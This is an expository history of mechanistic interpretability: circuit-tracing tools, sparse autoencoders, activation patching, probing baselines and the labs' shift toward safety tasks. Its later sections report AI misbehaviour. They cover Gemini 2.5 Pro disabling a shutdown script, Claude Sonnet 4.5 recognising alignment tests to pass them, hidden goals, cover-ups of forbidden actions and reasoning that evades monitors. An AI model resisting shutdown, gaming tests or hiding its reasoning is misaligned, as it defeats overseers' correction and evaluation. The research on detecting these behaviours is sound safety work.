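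*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) divides circuit analysis into four steps: training the dictionaries, finding the circuit, displaying and labelling it, and testing it by changing features. Plenty of software already existed for the first step, so the library covers the other three. It loads a model and its transcoders with one command and computes a graph with another. It works on models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion.

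The dependence on earlier tools is visible in the code. By default, the library's central object extends TransformerLens's model object, and users can switch to nnsight for models that TransformerLens doesn't support. The display comes from Anthropic. For Gemma 2 2B, the first release used transcoders from Gemma Scope, so the public version of Anthropic's method used dictionaries that Google had paid for.

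As a check, Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B. Before any change, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44 percent. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their value on a prompt about Oakland. "Sacramento" then became the most likely answer at 30 percent, and "Austin" fell to 9 percent. The original experiment had used Claude 3.5 Haiku and different transcoders, so its result wasn't specific to that model or those transcoders. But two leaders of the original work also took part in the replication.

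Neuronpedia put the library online for people who don't write code. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* reported that users had made almost 5,000 graphs, and the joint review later counted over 7,000. These numbers show that people tried the tool, but one visitor can make dozens of graphs, and making a graph doesn't mean the user discovered anything.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote a separate library, and Goodfire built its own version internally. According to the joint review, these independent efforts reproduced many of the original findings. The review also gives practical advice that papers often leave out, such as training transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

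The groups reached different conclusions about skip connections. A skip connection is an extra linear path from a transcoder's input to its output. It handles the linear part of what the layer does and leaves the rest to the features. The joint review found that skip connections reduced the reconstruction error on GPT-2 but generally didn't improve the graphs, although they helped somewhat on a small Llama model. DeepMind recommends them for Gemma 3 without reservation. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections produced more compact graphs, but the comparison they show uses a single prompt.

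People who had not worked on the library began to build on it within months. Zheng Zhao and four colleagues at Meta and the University of Edinburgh published *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* in October 2025. They credit the method of Dunefsky and colleagues in the main text, but mention only in a footnote that they computed their graphs with Hanna's software.

They studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Llama Scope is for the base version of that model, and they trained their own transcoders, one for each MLP layer. They had the model solve problems step by step and built a graph for each step. They measured properties of each graph, such as the number of active features and how densely those features were connected, and trained a classifier to predict from these measurements whether the step was correct.

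The score is the probability that the classifier rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50 percent. On arithmetic, the classifier scored 92 percent and the best alternative method scored 76. On word problems, the scores were 70 and 63. The arithmetic labels were quite reliable, because the team kept only steps on which a larger language model and an automatic check agreed. The method is still a poor error detector, though, because when set to catch 95 percent of the arithmetic mistakes, it also flagged 37 percent of the correct steps. The team considers it too computationally intensive for everyday use and presents it as a scientific instrument.

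*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to computer programs, using the same library and Gemma Scope's transcoders. It reports that the graphs again predict errors better than the alternatives. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4o decided which lines of code were wrong, so the classifier may have partly learned patterns in GPT-4o's judgments. Zhao was a lead author of both papers, so the second isn't an independent test of the first.

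*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* also follows Hanna and colleagues' version of the method, but with its own transcoders. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) takes finished graphs and groups their features automatically, which the joint review had listed as an open problem. Neuronpedia can display the grouped graphs.

### How people entered the field

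Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025. Nanda put the number at a couple of hundred. Both figures are estimates, and some of the growth may come from people renaming work they already did. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, argue that the money and attention around the term gave established researchers a reason to use it.

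Many newcomers arrived through mentoring programmes. In MATS, they spend several months on a project with an experienced researcher. Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask developed the BatchTopK SAE in Nanda's MATS group in 2024. The Anthropic Fellows Program, which produced circuit-tracer, works in a similar way. On both projects, the mentors had worked on the methods that the newcomers extended, and could probably tell them unpublished details, such as which settings had already failed.

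Other newcomers taught themselves with material such as ARENA, a course that teaches interpretability through programming exercises. The course used dictionaries from the first Gemma Scope, and DeepMind announced that it would switch to those from the second, so students practise on the same dictionaries that researchers use. The survey by Barez and colleagues also comes with notebooks that reproduce key findings.

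A newcomer also needs a question of a manageable size. At the end of 2022, Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in the field. McDougall and colleagues list 22 problems that their dictionaries might help to solve. One is to find out how Gemma 3 4B adds numbers and whether it uses the method Anthropic described for Claude. A student who takes this on already has a published result to compare with, a model to download, and transcoders for all the model's layers.

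Researchers could publish such projects at workshops. BlackboxNLP, a workshop that began in 2018 and grew out of older research on language models, published both the Gemma Scope and circuit-tracer papers. The machine learning conference ICML hosted a workshop specifically on mechanistic interpretability in 2024.

Money for tools came from companies, government and philanthropy. Google DeepMind paid for the Gemma Scope releases, and Anthropic paid for the Anthropic Fellows. *CLT-Forge*, an academic library for training cross-layer transcoders, had support from the German research ministry and three philanthropic funders: Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

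### Closed models and ready-made questions

Outsiders can apply Anthropic's procedure to another model, but without Claude's weights they can't check a particular graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku or test it with new experiments. Lieberum and colleagues likewise said that the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 were harder for the wider community to build on.

Small open models are only a partial substitute. The joint review reports that the behaviours and mechanisms found in them are often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. Gemma 2 2B can recall a state capital in two steps, but planning and deception are hard to study in a model that rarely does either. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet used circuits to study refusals, jailbreaks or misleading chains of thought systematically, and researchers had only Anthropic's individual cases.

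Ready-made tools may also influence what people choose to study. Before releasing their library, Hanna and colleagues could find many packages for training dictionaries but only one for finding circuits from them. Much research used dictionaries, but little of it connected features into circuits. They attribute this to the lack of tools, and the papers that followed their release fit this explanation. But circuits are also harder to study than single features, and interest in them might have grown anyway because Anthropic's papers had just drawn attention to them.

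Convenience may have affected the choice of models too. Neuronpedia builds graphs only for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, and the free version of circuit-tracer on Google's servers supports only Gemma 2 2B. He and colleagues generated their code with the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, although Gemma Scope's transcoders were trained on the base version. Earlier work at DeepMind suggests that SAEs often carry over between base and chat versions, so the mismatch may not be a serious flaw. Still, a team that had to train its own transcoders would presumably have trained them on the model it was studying, as Zhao's team did.

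However, the people who made these tools have also encouraged different kinds of work. McDougall and colleagues say they are less excited about new SAE designs, and ask for tasks on which SAEs can compete with simple alternatives. The joint review suggests several ways to form hypotheses without attribution graphs, including just observing how a model responds to well-chosen prompts. Nanda, who helped make many of the tools, thinks mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular relative to other alignment research.

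Teaching material also shapes what newcomers read. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular tutorials and guides often begin their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. Someone who learned the field from these guides could start quickly with TransformerLens and a downloaded dictionary, but might never hear of earlier researchers who had asked many of the same questions.

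## The earlier language-model research that the field did not build on

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016, including single neurons, attention heads and the information each layer holds. When mechanistic interpretability researchers began studying language models in 2021, they took up many of the same questions but for some years made little use of the existing answers. They built steadily on their own results, but they also repeated work that others had already done.

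### Two communities with one subject

Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote a history of the split. Both come from the older NLP community and cite their own early papers, so this is one side's account, although Chris Olah and Neel Nanda gave feedback on it.

The first NLP studies mostly dealt with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Interest in interpretability grew quickly once transformers arrived, and in 2020 the ACL, the main NLP conference, added a track for it.

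Olah's group came from computer vision, where interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier's decision. Researchers had begun to distrust these maps, and Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set the study of circuits apart from them. The approach was new in computer vision, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that its goals and methods directly continued existing work in NLP.

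Many of those who joined the field came from AI safety, and some had no background in machine learning. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in alignment opposed publishing because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the more mundane reasons for not publishing that he usually heard from safety researchers outside academia: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy.

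Academics avoided the field too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which recounts Krueger's list, quotes Saphra comparing their attitude to people's suspicion of someone who wants to recruit them to a religion. Curious NLP researchers had no obvious place to start. As late as 2024, Bereska and Gavves found the most accessible introductions scattered across blogs and lists.

### Who invented activation patching

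Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. It is one of the basic tools of mechanistic interpretability, and NLP researchers were using it by 2020.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied which parts of GPT-2 produce gender stereotypes. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4 percent and "he" 3.1 percent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To measure a single neuron's contribution to this shift, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set the neuron to the activation it has with "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the neuron's indirect effect. If the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.28, for example, the neuron would account for only a small part of the shift.

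The idea comes from causal inference. A drug may affect a patient directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, and researchers want to separate the two effects. In GPT-2, the neuron corresponds to the aspirin. Vig and colleagues found that much of the gender effect passed through relatively few neurons and attention heads, and they released their code.

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used interventions to test whether the language model BERT follows a particular algorithm. "Dance" implies "move", but "not move" implies "not dance". A program could handle such cases by working out how the two words are related and reversing the relation if the sentence contains "not". If BERT does the same, it must store the relation somewhere, and copying the stored relation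 from one example to another should change BERT's answer in the same way it would change the program's. BERT's answers changed in this way on large subsets of the examples.

Two years later, Kevin Meng and others used patching to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda's popular guide to the field, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer*, then credited the technique to their paper. The guide was meant to be a canonical source for newcomers, so the mistake was likely to spread. The technique also went by "causal tracing", "interchange intervention", "causal mediation analysis" and "representation denoising", so someone who searched for one name could easily miss papers that used another.

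Nobody has measured how much time the field lost because of this. It was probably not much, because the technique is simple enough to implement from a description. There is better evidence that the 2022 paper used a less reliable version of it.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes patching as three runs. The model first reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. It then reads a corrupted prompt. In the third run, it reads the corrupted prompt again with one activation restored from the first run. If the model answers "Paris" again, that activation matters. Vig's team had corrupted prompts by swapping words, which here would mean replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Meng's team added random noise to the subject's embeddings.

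Zhang and Nanda compared noise and swapped words on the same tasks. With noise, the MLP layers around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL stood out clearly as important for recalling facts. This peak was hardly noticeable with swapped words, and the peaks under noise were two to five times higher. On a second task, where GPT-2 Small has to work out which of two people received something, the two methods picked out different attention heads. Noise also made one head look harmful, though earlier work had found it helpful.

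They suspect that noise breaks some of the model's mechanisms by giving it inputs unlike those it normally processes, and they recommend swapping words instead. But they don't call the results from noise illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak. Swapping also requires carefully matched pairs of prompts, which noise doesn't, so Meng's team could have preferred noise even if they knew the 2020 work well. At most, we can conclude that people who learned patching from the 2022 paper probably learned a worse method.

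The credit was easier to correct. Nanda had corrected the attribution by September 2023, in a paper with Zhang that cites Vig's paper for the technique. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which Geiger co-wrote, proposes using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces patching as an application of Vig's method. Later work on circuits also depends on the idea. In 2024, Marks and colleagues computed indirect effects for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features using a version of Vig's measure.

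### Probes and the baseline they lacked

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations seem to contain that information. NLP researchers reported many such findings between 2016 and 2019, then found that a lot of them were hard to interpret.

A probe can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer off the activations. In several early studies, probes appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. As a remedy, Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) also trained probes to predict random labels, with each word keeping the same label wherever it appeared. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them well has presumably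 memorised them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

Suppose one probe scores 97 percent on parts of speech and 92 percent on random labels, while another scores 96 and 70. Selectivity is the gap between the two scores, which is 5 points for the first probe and 26 for the second, so the second is much better evidence about the model despite its slightly lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than multilayer ones and about as accurate.

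Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects, which may be there by coincidence. Vig and colleagues developed their method partly to address this problem. Geiger and colleagues used probes with controls to find where BERT might store the relation between two words, and interventions to test whether the model used that information.

NLP researchers built on one another's work much as SAE researchers did later. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reused Hewitt and Liang's data and released an extended version of their code. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) then questioned the assumption behind their random-label test, that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its new kind of probe scored 74 percent on random labels, which should have made it the least selective of the probes tested, but the paper's other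 experiments suggested the opposite.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers had to relearn some of this. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that many of the objections to probes also apply to SAEs, including the lack of evidence that the model uses what they find. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reports that SAEs score about as well on random networks as on trained ones, and NLP researchers had published similar warnings about probes in 2018 and 2019. Cunningham and colleagues used random directions for comparison, but these came from a trained model, so they didn't test for this problem. Anyone who knew the probing literature already had a reason to try a random network, though we can only guess whether an earlier warning would have changed anyone's plans.

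Control tasks are now common in research on model internals. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the real probes almost perfectly tracked whether a running count was odd or even, while the control probes did no better than guessing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a model's step-by-step reasoning. Patching was more likely to succeed with activations from early steps, so a probe could predict success from a step's position alone. The paper therefore includes control probes that could use only a step's position, and others trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position.

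### The complaint of reinvention

In 2023 the NLP researchers' frustration became public. Jacob Andreas joked on social media that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, complained that a new paper ignored about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents and better baselines.

The complaint is fair about patching and probing, but not about all of the field's work. NLP researchers had described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour before Anthropic wrote about induction heads, but Anthropic explained how two heads work together, which Saphra and Wiegreffe count as an advance. They also concede that mechanistic interpretability made the whole subject popular, and that nobody should take the energy and opportunities it brought for granted. Charities connected with effective altruism gave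 millions in grants, and students wanted to work in the area.

In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) report the newer community's reply that its detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave. They think the clash eventually led to a productive dialogue. Their history draws on Saphra and Wiegreffe's, so it is only partly independent.

Money and enthusiasm supported much of the shared software and training that let newcomers build on each other's results. They can't make a method new, but a field can benefit from them even while it neglects earlier research.

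### Following Anthropic

Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that work from Anthropic often becomes the focus of the field, as SAEs did after 2023. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) is more critical and argues that interpretability should get attention according to its track record, not mainly because of "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

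Olah's personal influence is easy to document. An early forum post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, aimed to teach readers to think about problems from Olah's perspective. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts Olah near the centre of the field's history, but warns that Amodei's own years at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colour this view. None of this proves that researchers deferred to Olah against the evidence.

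During the SAE years, other groups seem to have followed Anthropic more in what they studied than in how they studied it. Google DeepMind and OpenAI soon replaced Anthropic's SAE design with better ones, and Anthropic adopted transcoders from outside researchers. Some concentration on one topic was also necessary, since laboratories can improve each other's autoencoders only if they all work on autoencoders, but it creates a risk that they all make the same mistake.

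Hendrycks also has a stake in the argument. The essay recommends representation engineering, a rival approach that studies patterns across many neurons, and Hendrycks co-wrote the paper on it that Belinkov criticised for ignoring earlier work. The essay also lists saliency maps among the failed mechanistic methods, although Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from them.

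Christopher Potts of Stanford, who co-wrote the 2020 paper with Geiger, defends interpretability but shares some of the sceptics' doubts. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them, and biologists study living things without despairing. It also gives examples of practical use. For instance, researchers drew on the discovery of induction heads to design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. But many of the other examples come from interpretability in a very broad sense, including informal analysis by engineers, and they do little to defend SAEs in particular.

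Potts is most critical of the field on safety. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without analysing circuits. Potts advises the field to build firmer theory, study problems people care about instead of only toy examples, and diversify away from AI safety.

### How far the communities have merged

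Potts wrote the essay for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised for researchers from industry and universities. Such a meeting would have been less likely a few years earlier. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, as well as academics, including Geiger.

The survey by Barez and colleagues traces the field back to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1986 and Jeffrey Elman in 1991, and treats control tasks as part of mechanistic interpretability. Saphra is a co-author, as is Yanai Elazar, who had worked on testing probes by removing information from a model. Barez and colleagues conclude that scattered communities have increasingly converged under the newer name.

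A joint survey shows that mechanistic interpretability and NLP researchers are willing to write together, but not how much of the older literature an average newcomer reads. The routine use of control tasks is more convincing, because it changes how researchers run their experiments. The two groups were slower to share conferences. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe found that mechanistic interpretability researchers still mostly avoided specialised NLP venues, as Nanda had conceded the year before.

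Researchers can therefore build steadily on work from their own community while making little use of work from another. In the early 2020s, NLP researchers extended and corrected one another's work on probes, and the newer mechanistic interpretability community did the same with circuits and features, but the two groups drew on each other's work much less. Someone who judged mechanistic interpretability only by how often its researchers reused each other's results would have seen steady progress and had no reason to suspect this gap.

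## Disappointing practical tests and the laboratories' change of course

For most of 2024, researchers judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how well they rebuilt a model's activations. In early 2025 several groups ran more practical tests of whether SAEs helped detect concepts in a model, or change what the model does, better than existing simple methods. Usually they didn't, and the Google DeepMind team behind two of the leading SAE designs decided to spend less time on them.

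### Three tests against simple methods

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, published in March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two ways of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The simpler one was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The other was a classifier that could use only a few of the SAE dictionary's features. The team expected the SAE classifier to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, such as harmful prompts being shorter.

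The opposite happened. The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt missing from their training data. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds. Training SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE had probably discarded some of the information about harmful intent.

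Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels and chose four conditions where they expected SAEs to help: little training data, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data that differs from the training data. The baselines were logistic regression and other standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

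SAE probes performed best on some of the 113 datasets, but almost any method would do so across that many, and a win is only useful if one can tell in advance where it will happen. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a researcher who tries several methods on each dataset and keeps the one that does best on held-out examples. Adding SAE probes to the methods tried brought no consistent improvement. SAEs had also looked promising for spotting mislabelled data and spurious correlations, but simple baselines did about as well.

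*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, tested steering as well as detection. They took 500 concepts from descriptions of SAE features and used each method to steer Gemma 2 toward including the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method got no credit for an answer that discussed the concept but ignored the instruction.

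Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89 on average, while steering with SAE features scored about 0.17. A steering vector made by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it scored about 0.24. So steering with a single direction did badly in general, and SAEs did somewhat worse than the simplest way of finding a direction. The subtraction method also beat SAEs at detecting concepts.

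The poor steering results came partly from picking the wrong features. A feature that is active on text about a concept may do little to make the model produce such text. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov reported later in 2025 that choosing features by their effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times better, enough to compete with methods that learn from labelled examples. Anthropic returned to the problem in May 2026 with a note on using a feature's downstream connections to predict whether it will steer the model.

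These tests are the best evidence so far that researchers in this field can correct their own mistakes. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who had worked on DeepMind's SAE designs, both co-wrote the first two papers, so they were publishing evidence against their own method. *AxBench* was an outside check by a group that included Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts, who had been running interventions on BERT in 2020. They could test SAEs without training their own because DeepMind had released Gemma Scope. But the correction was slow. These comparisons came more than a year after Anthropic's first SAE paper, although linear probes were available the whole time.

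### Searching without knowing what to look for

All three tests began with a concept that the researchers could already name. Researchers can usually collect labelled examples of such a concept and train a probe on them, which gives the probe a large advantage. An SAE doesn't use labels, and it computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. A probe is probably the better starting point for detecting a known concept, but researchers can't train one this way if they don't know what to look for.

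DeepMind's researchers came to think that SAEs are useful mainly in this second situation. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, cite features that track whether a model can recall any facts about the person or thing mentioned in the text. The search for these features didn't involve refusals, yet changing the features affected whether the model said it didn't know an answer. This makes the finding more convincing than it would be if someone had built a direction to produce refusals.

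In another example, some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others, who didn't know the goal, had to find it. SAEs helped, but Nanda and colleagues point out that the investigators had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so parts of the solution amounted to an elaborate text search. They also include the discovery that Claude plans its rhymes as an example, although that came from transcoders rather than SAEs. OpenAI researchers later used an SAE to study emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

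This evidence counts, but it is less rigorous than the evidence against SAEs, because people publish the discoveries that worked and nobody has counted the hours of reading features that led nowhere. The cases where SAEs beat other methods at detection are also modest. In one study, detectors built on SAEs identified personal information better than the alternatives, but did worse when all the text was in English.

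A simpler verdict has spread outside the field. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* tells general readers that attempts to use these maps of features in practice "generally failed to outperform simpler methods". That is roughly right for detecting and steering known concepts, but it leaves out using the maps to discover unknown ones.

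### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

DeepMind's team had already lowered the priority of SAE research in March 2025. In December it also gave up its main goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Nanda and colleagues said they were disappointed with the progress of such work, including their own. They now choose problems they think matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and use whatever method solves them.

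They openly criticize their work in 2024. They had taken up SAEs in the hope of getting an interpretable description of any activation, but in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* they learned little about whether this was possible. They did learn that SAEs still worked on larger models, and they found designs with less error at a given sparsity. But they didn't know how to interpret the error, and getting it to zero was unrealistic. If one SAE loses 5 percent of a model's performance and a new one loses 4 percent, it isn't clear what anyone can do with the new one that they couldn't do with the old one. In hindsight, they think they could have progressed much faster if they had tested SAEs on tasks from the start.

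Their remedy is to start with a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would clearly help with safety. Researchers usually can't measure progress towards it directly, because it concerns future models. So they choose a proxy task, an objective task on today's models, and ask whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal. Then they try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and invent new ones only if those fail.

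In one case from the team's own work, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when asked in the prompt to allow the shutdown. Without examining the model's internals, the team investigated whether this was a sign of self-preservation. They read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

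Proxy tasks can be broad, such as finding a model's hidden goal or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. In an exploratory project, researchers can even pick the task at the end, to check what they found. DeepMind's researchers aim to limit open exploration to about two weeks, and they recommend moving on if no task can confirm the insight by then.

A bad proxy can mislead researchers, just as reconstruction error did. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts like "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on an easy benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. Two of SAEBench's tasks had turned out to have a similar flaw. Testing on tasks gives researchers more chances to find their mistakes, but they still have to check the tasks themselves.

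### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The leading example in DeepMind's argument comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and took the most ethical action in order to pass, so the tests were measuring whether it recognised them.

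Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that stood for being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran. If h is an activation and v is that direction, then

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength. With its awareness of the test partly suppressed, the model misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases.

The best version of v came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs didn't beat it, although Nanda and colleagues would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept. The usual alternative, writing more realistic tests, is hard because the model can recognise text that a language model wrote. Changing activations therefore had an advantage here over working from outside the model, even though *AxBench* had found prompting far better for ordinary steering.

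The 8 percent figure may be flawed. The direction might contain some concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour that the team measured. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they consider it important to rule out.

The Sonnet 4.5 work is good evidence that a task can show which method works, but weaker evidence for their advice that researchers should let tasks guide them from the beginning. Lindsey's team says it usually starts with an interesting question and tries things freely until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. DeepMind's researchers reply that the team is unusually good at exploration and that most people should keep tasks as a guardrail.

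### The dispute over planned research

In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to this way of choosing research. Ngo argued that if people ask how their work will have an impact, where their comparative advantage lies and whether the work will bring benefits within ten years, they will tend to miss important scientific discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories.

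In the discussion that followed, Ngo distinguished scientific from engineering approaches to making models more aligned. A scientific approach might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it works, people will know in advance that it has worked. Ngo sees ambitious interpretability as an attempt at this. Pragmatic interpretability is nominally engineering, but Ngo fears that it could drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. For example, a project to stop models from behaving differently in tests could end up as a better way to show people that models are dangerous.

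Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that nearly all progress comes from incremental work. Shah argued that methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody can be sure beforehand that they will. Shah also complained that Ngo's criticism assumed that reducing the risk requires a deep understanding of intelligence, which many readers don't believe. Ngo replied that this was not quite the view behind the criticism, and that people must attempt something principled to contribute reliably, because engineering might help only by luck and can do harm.

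So the two disagree mainly about whether many partial improvements together reduce risk substantially. If these improvements do, DeepMind's approach is sensible even if it misses some discoveries. Nanda and colleagues concede that open-ended research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. But they expect too many researchers to choose it anyway, because it is enjoyable.

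The history of SAEs doesn't settle whether researchers should choose topics by their expected payoff, but it suggests that they can pursue a goal and still explore freely. SAE research had a safety goal from the start, and its researchers had plenty of freedom. For a long time, though, they lacked an intermediate test that SAEs could fail. Ngo objects to choosing topics by their expected payoff, and someone could accept that objection and still have compared SAEs with linear probes in 2023.

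### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of direction a year later. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, but at several levels of abstraction.

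One reason is that monitors may soon catch fewer problems by reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning internally, monitors will have to inspect activations. DeepMind's shutdown example, where reading the reasoning was enough, may not apply to such models.

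The second reason is that models have caused real incidents. Lindsey mentions attacks on people and computer systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking and what in its situation led it to act, and interpretability researchers are used to such questions.

Both laboratories have now moved from seeking complete understanding towards specific safety problems, but for different reasons. DeepMind's researchers described how they had failed to learn from their measurements and which tests exposed that failure. Anthropic's reason was an urgent need for monitoring, which would be a good reason to change priorities even if every earlier method had worked well. Anthropic's change is therefore weaker evidence than DeepMind's that the field was correcting a mistake.

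### From the J-lens to the J++ lens

Anthropic's recent work also shows what researchers carried over from the SAE years. *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) presented research by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who drew on a neuroscience theory that a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns an activation in the middle of a model into a ranked list of words.

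Take the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is". A model presumably has to identify Mars before it can answer, but it never writes "Mars". An older method, the logit lens, looks for such hidden steps by applying the model's final conversion to word scores directly to the activation. This ignores whatever the remaining layers would have done. The J-lens replaces those layers with their average effect:

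J = average of (change in final stream / change in stream at this layer)

scores = W_U × norm(J h)

Here h is the activation, norm is the model's final rescaling, and W_U turns the stream into word scores. J is a table of slopes, one for each pair of numbers in the two streams, averaged over many texts and positions. Suppose raising one number in h by 1 raises the score of "Mars" by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 in three texts. Ignoring the rescaling, the average slope is 0.8, so if that number is 2, it adds 1.6 to the score.

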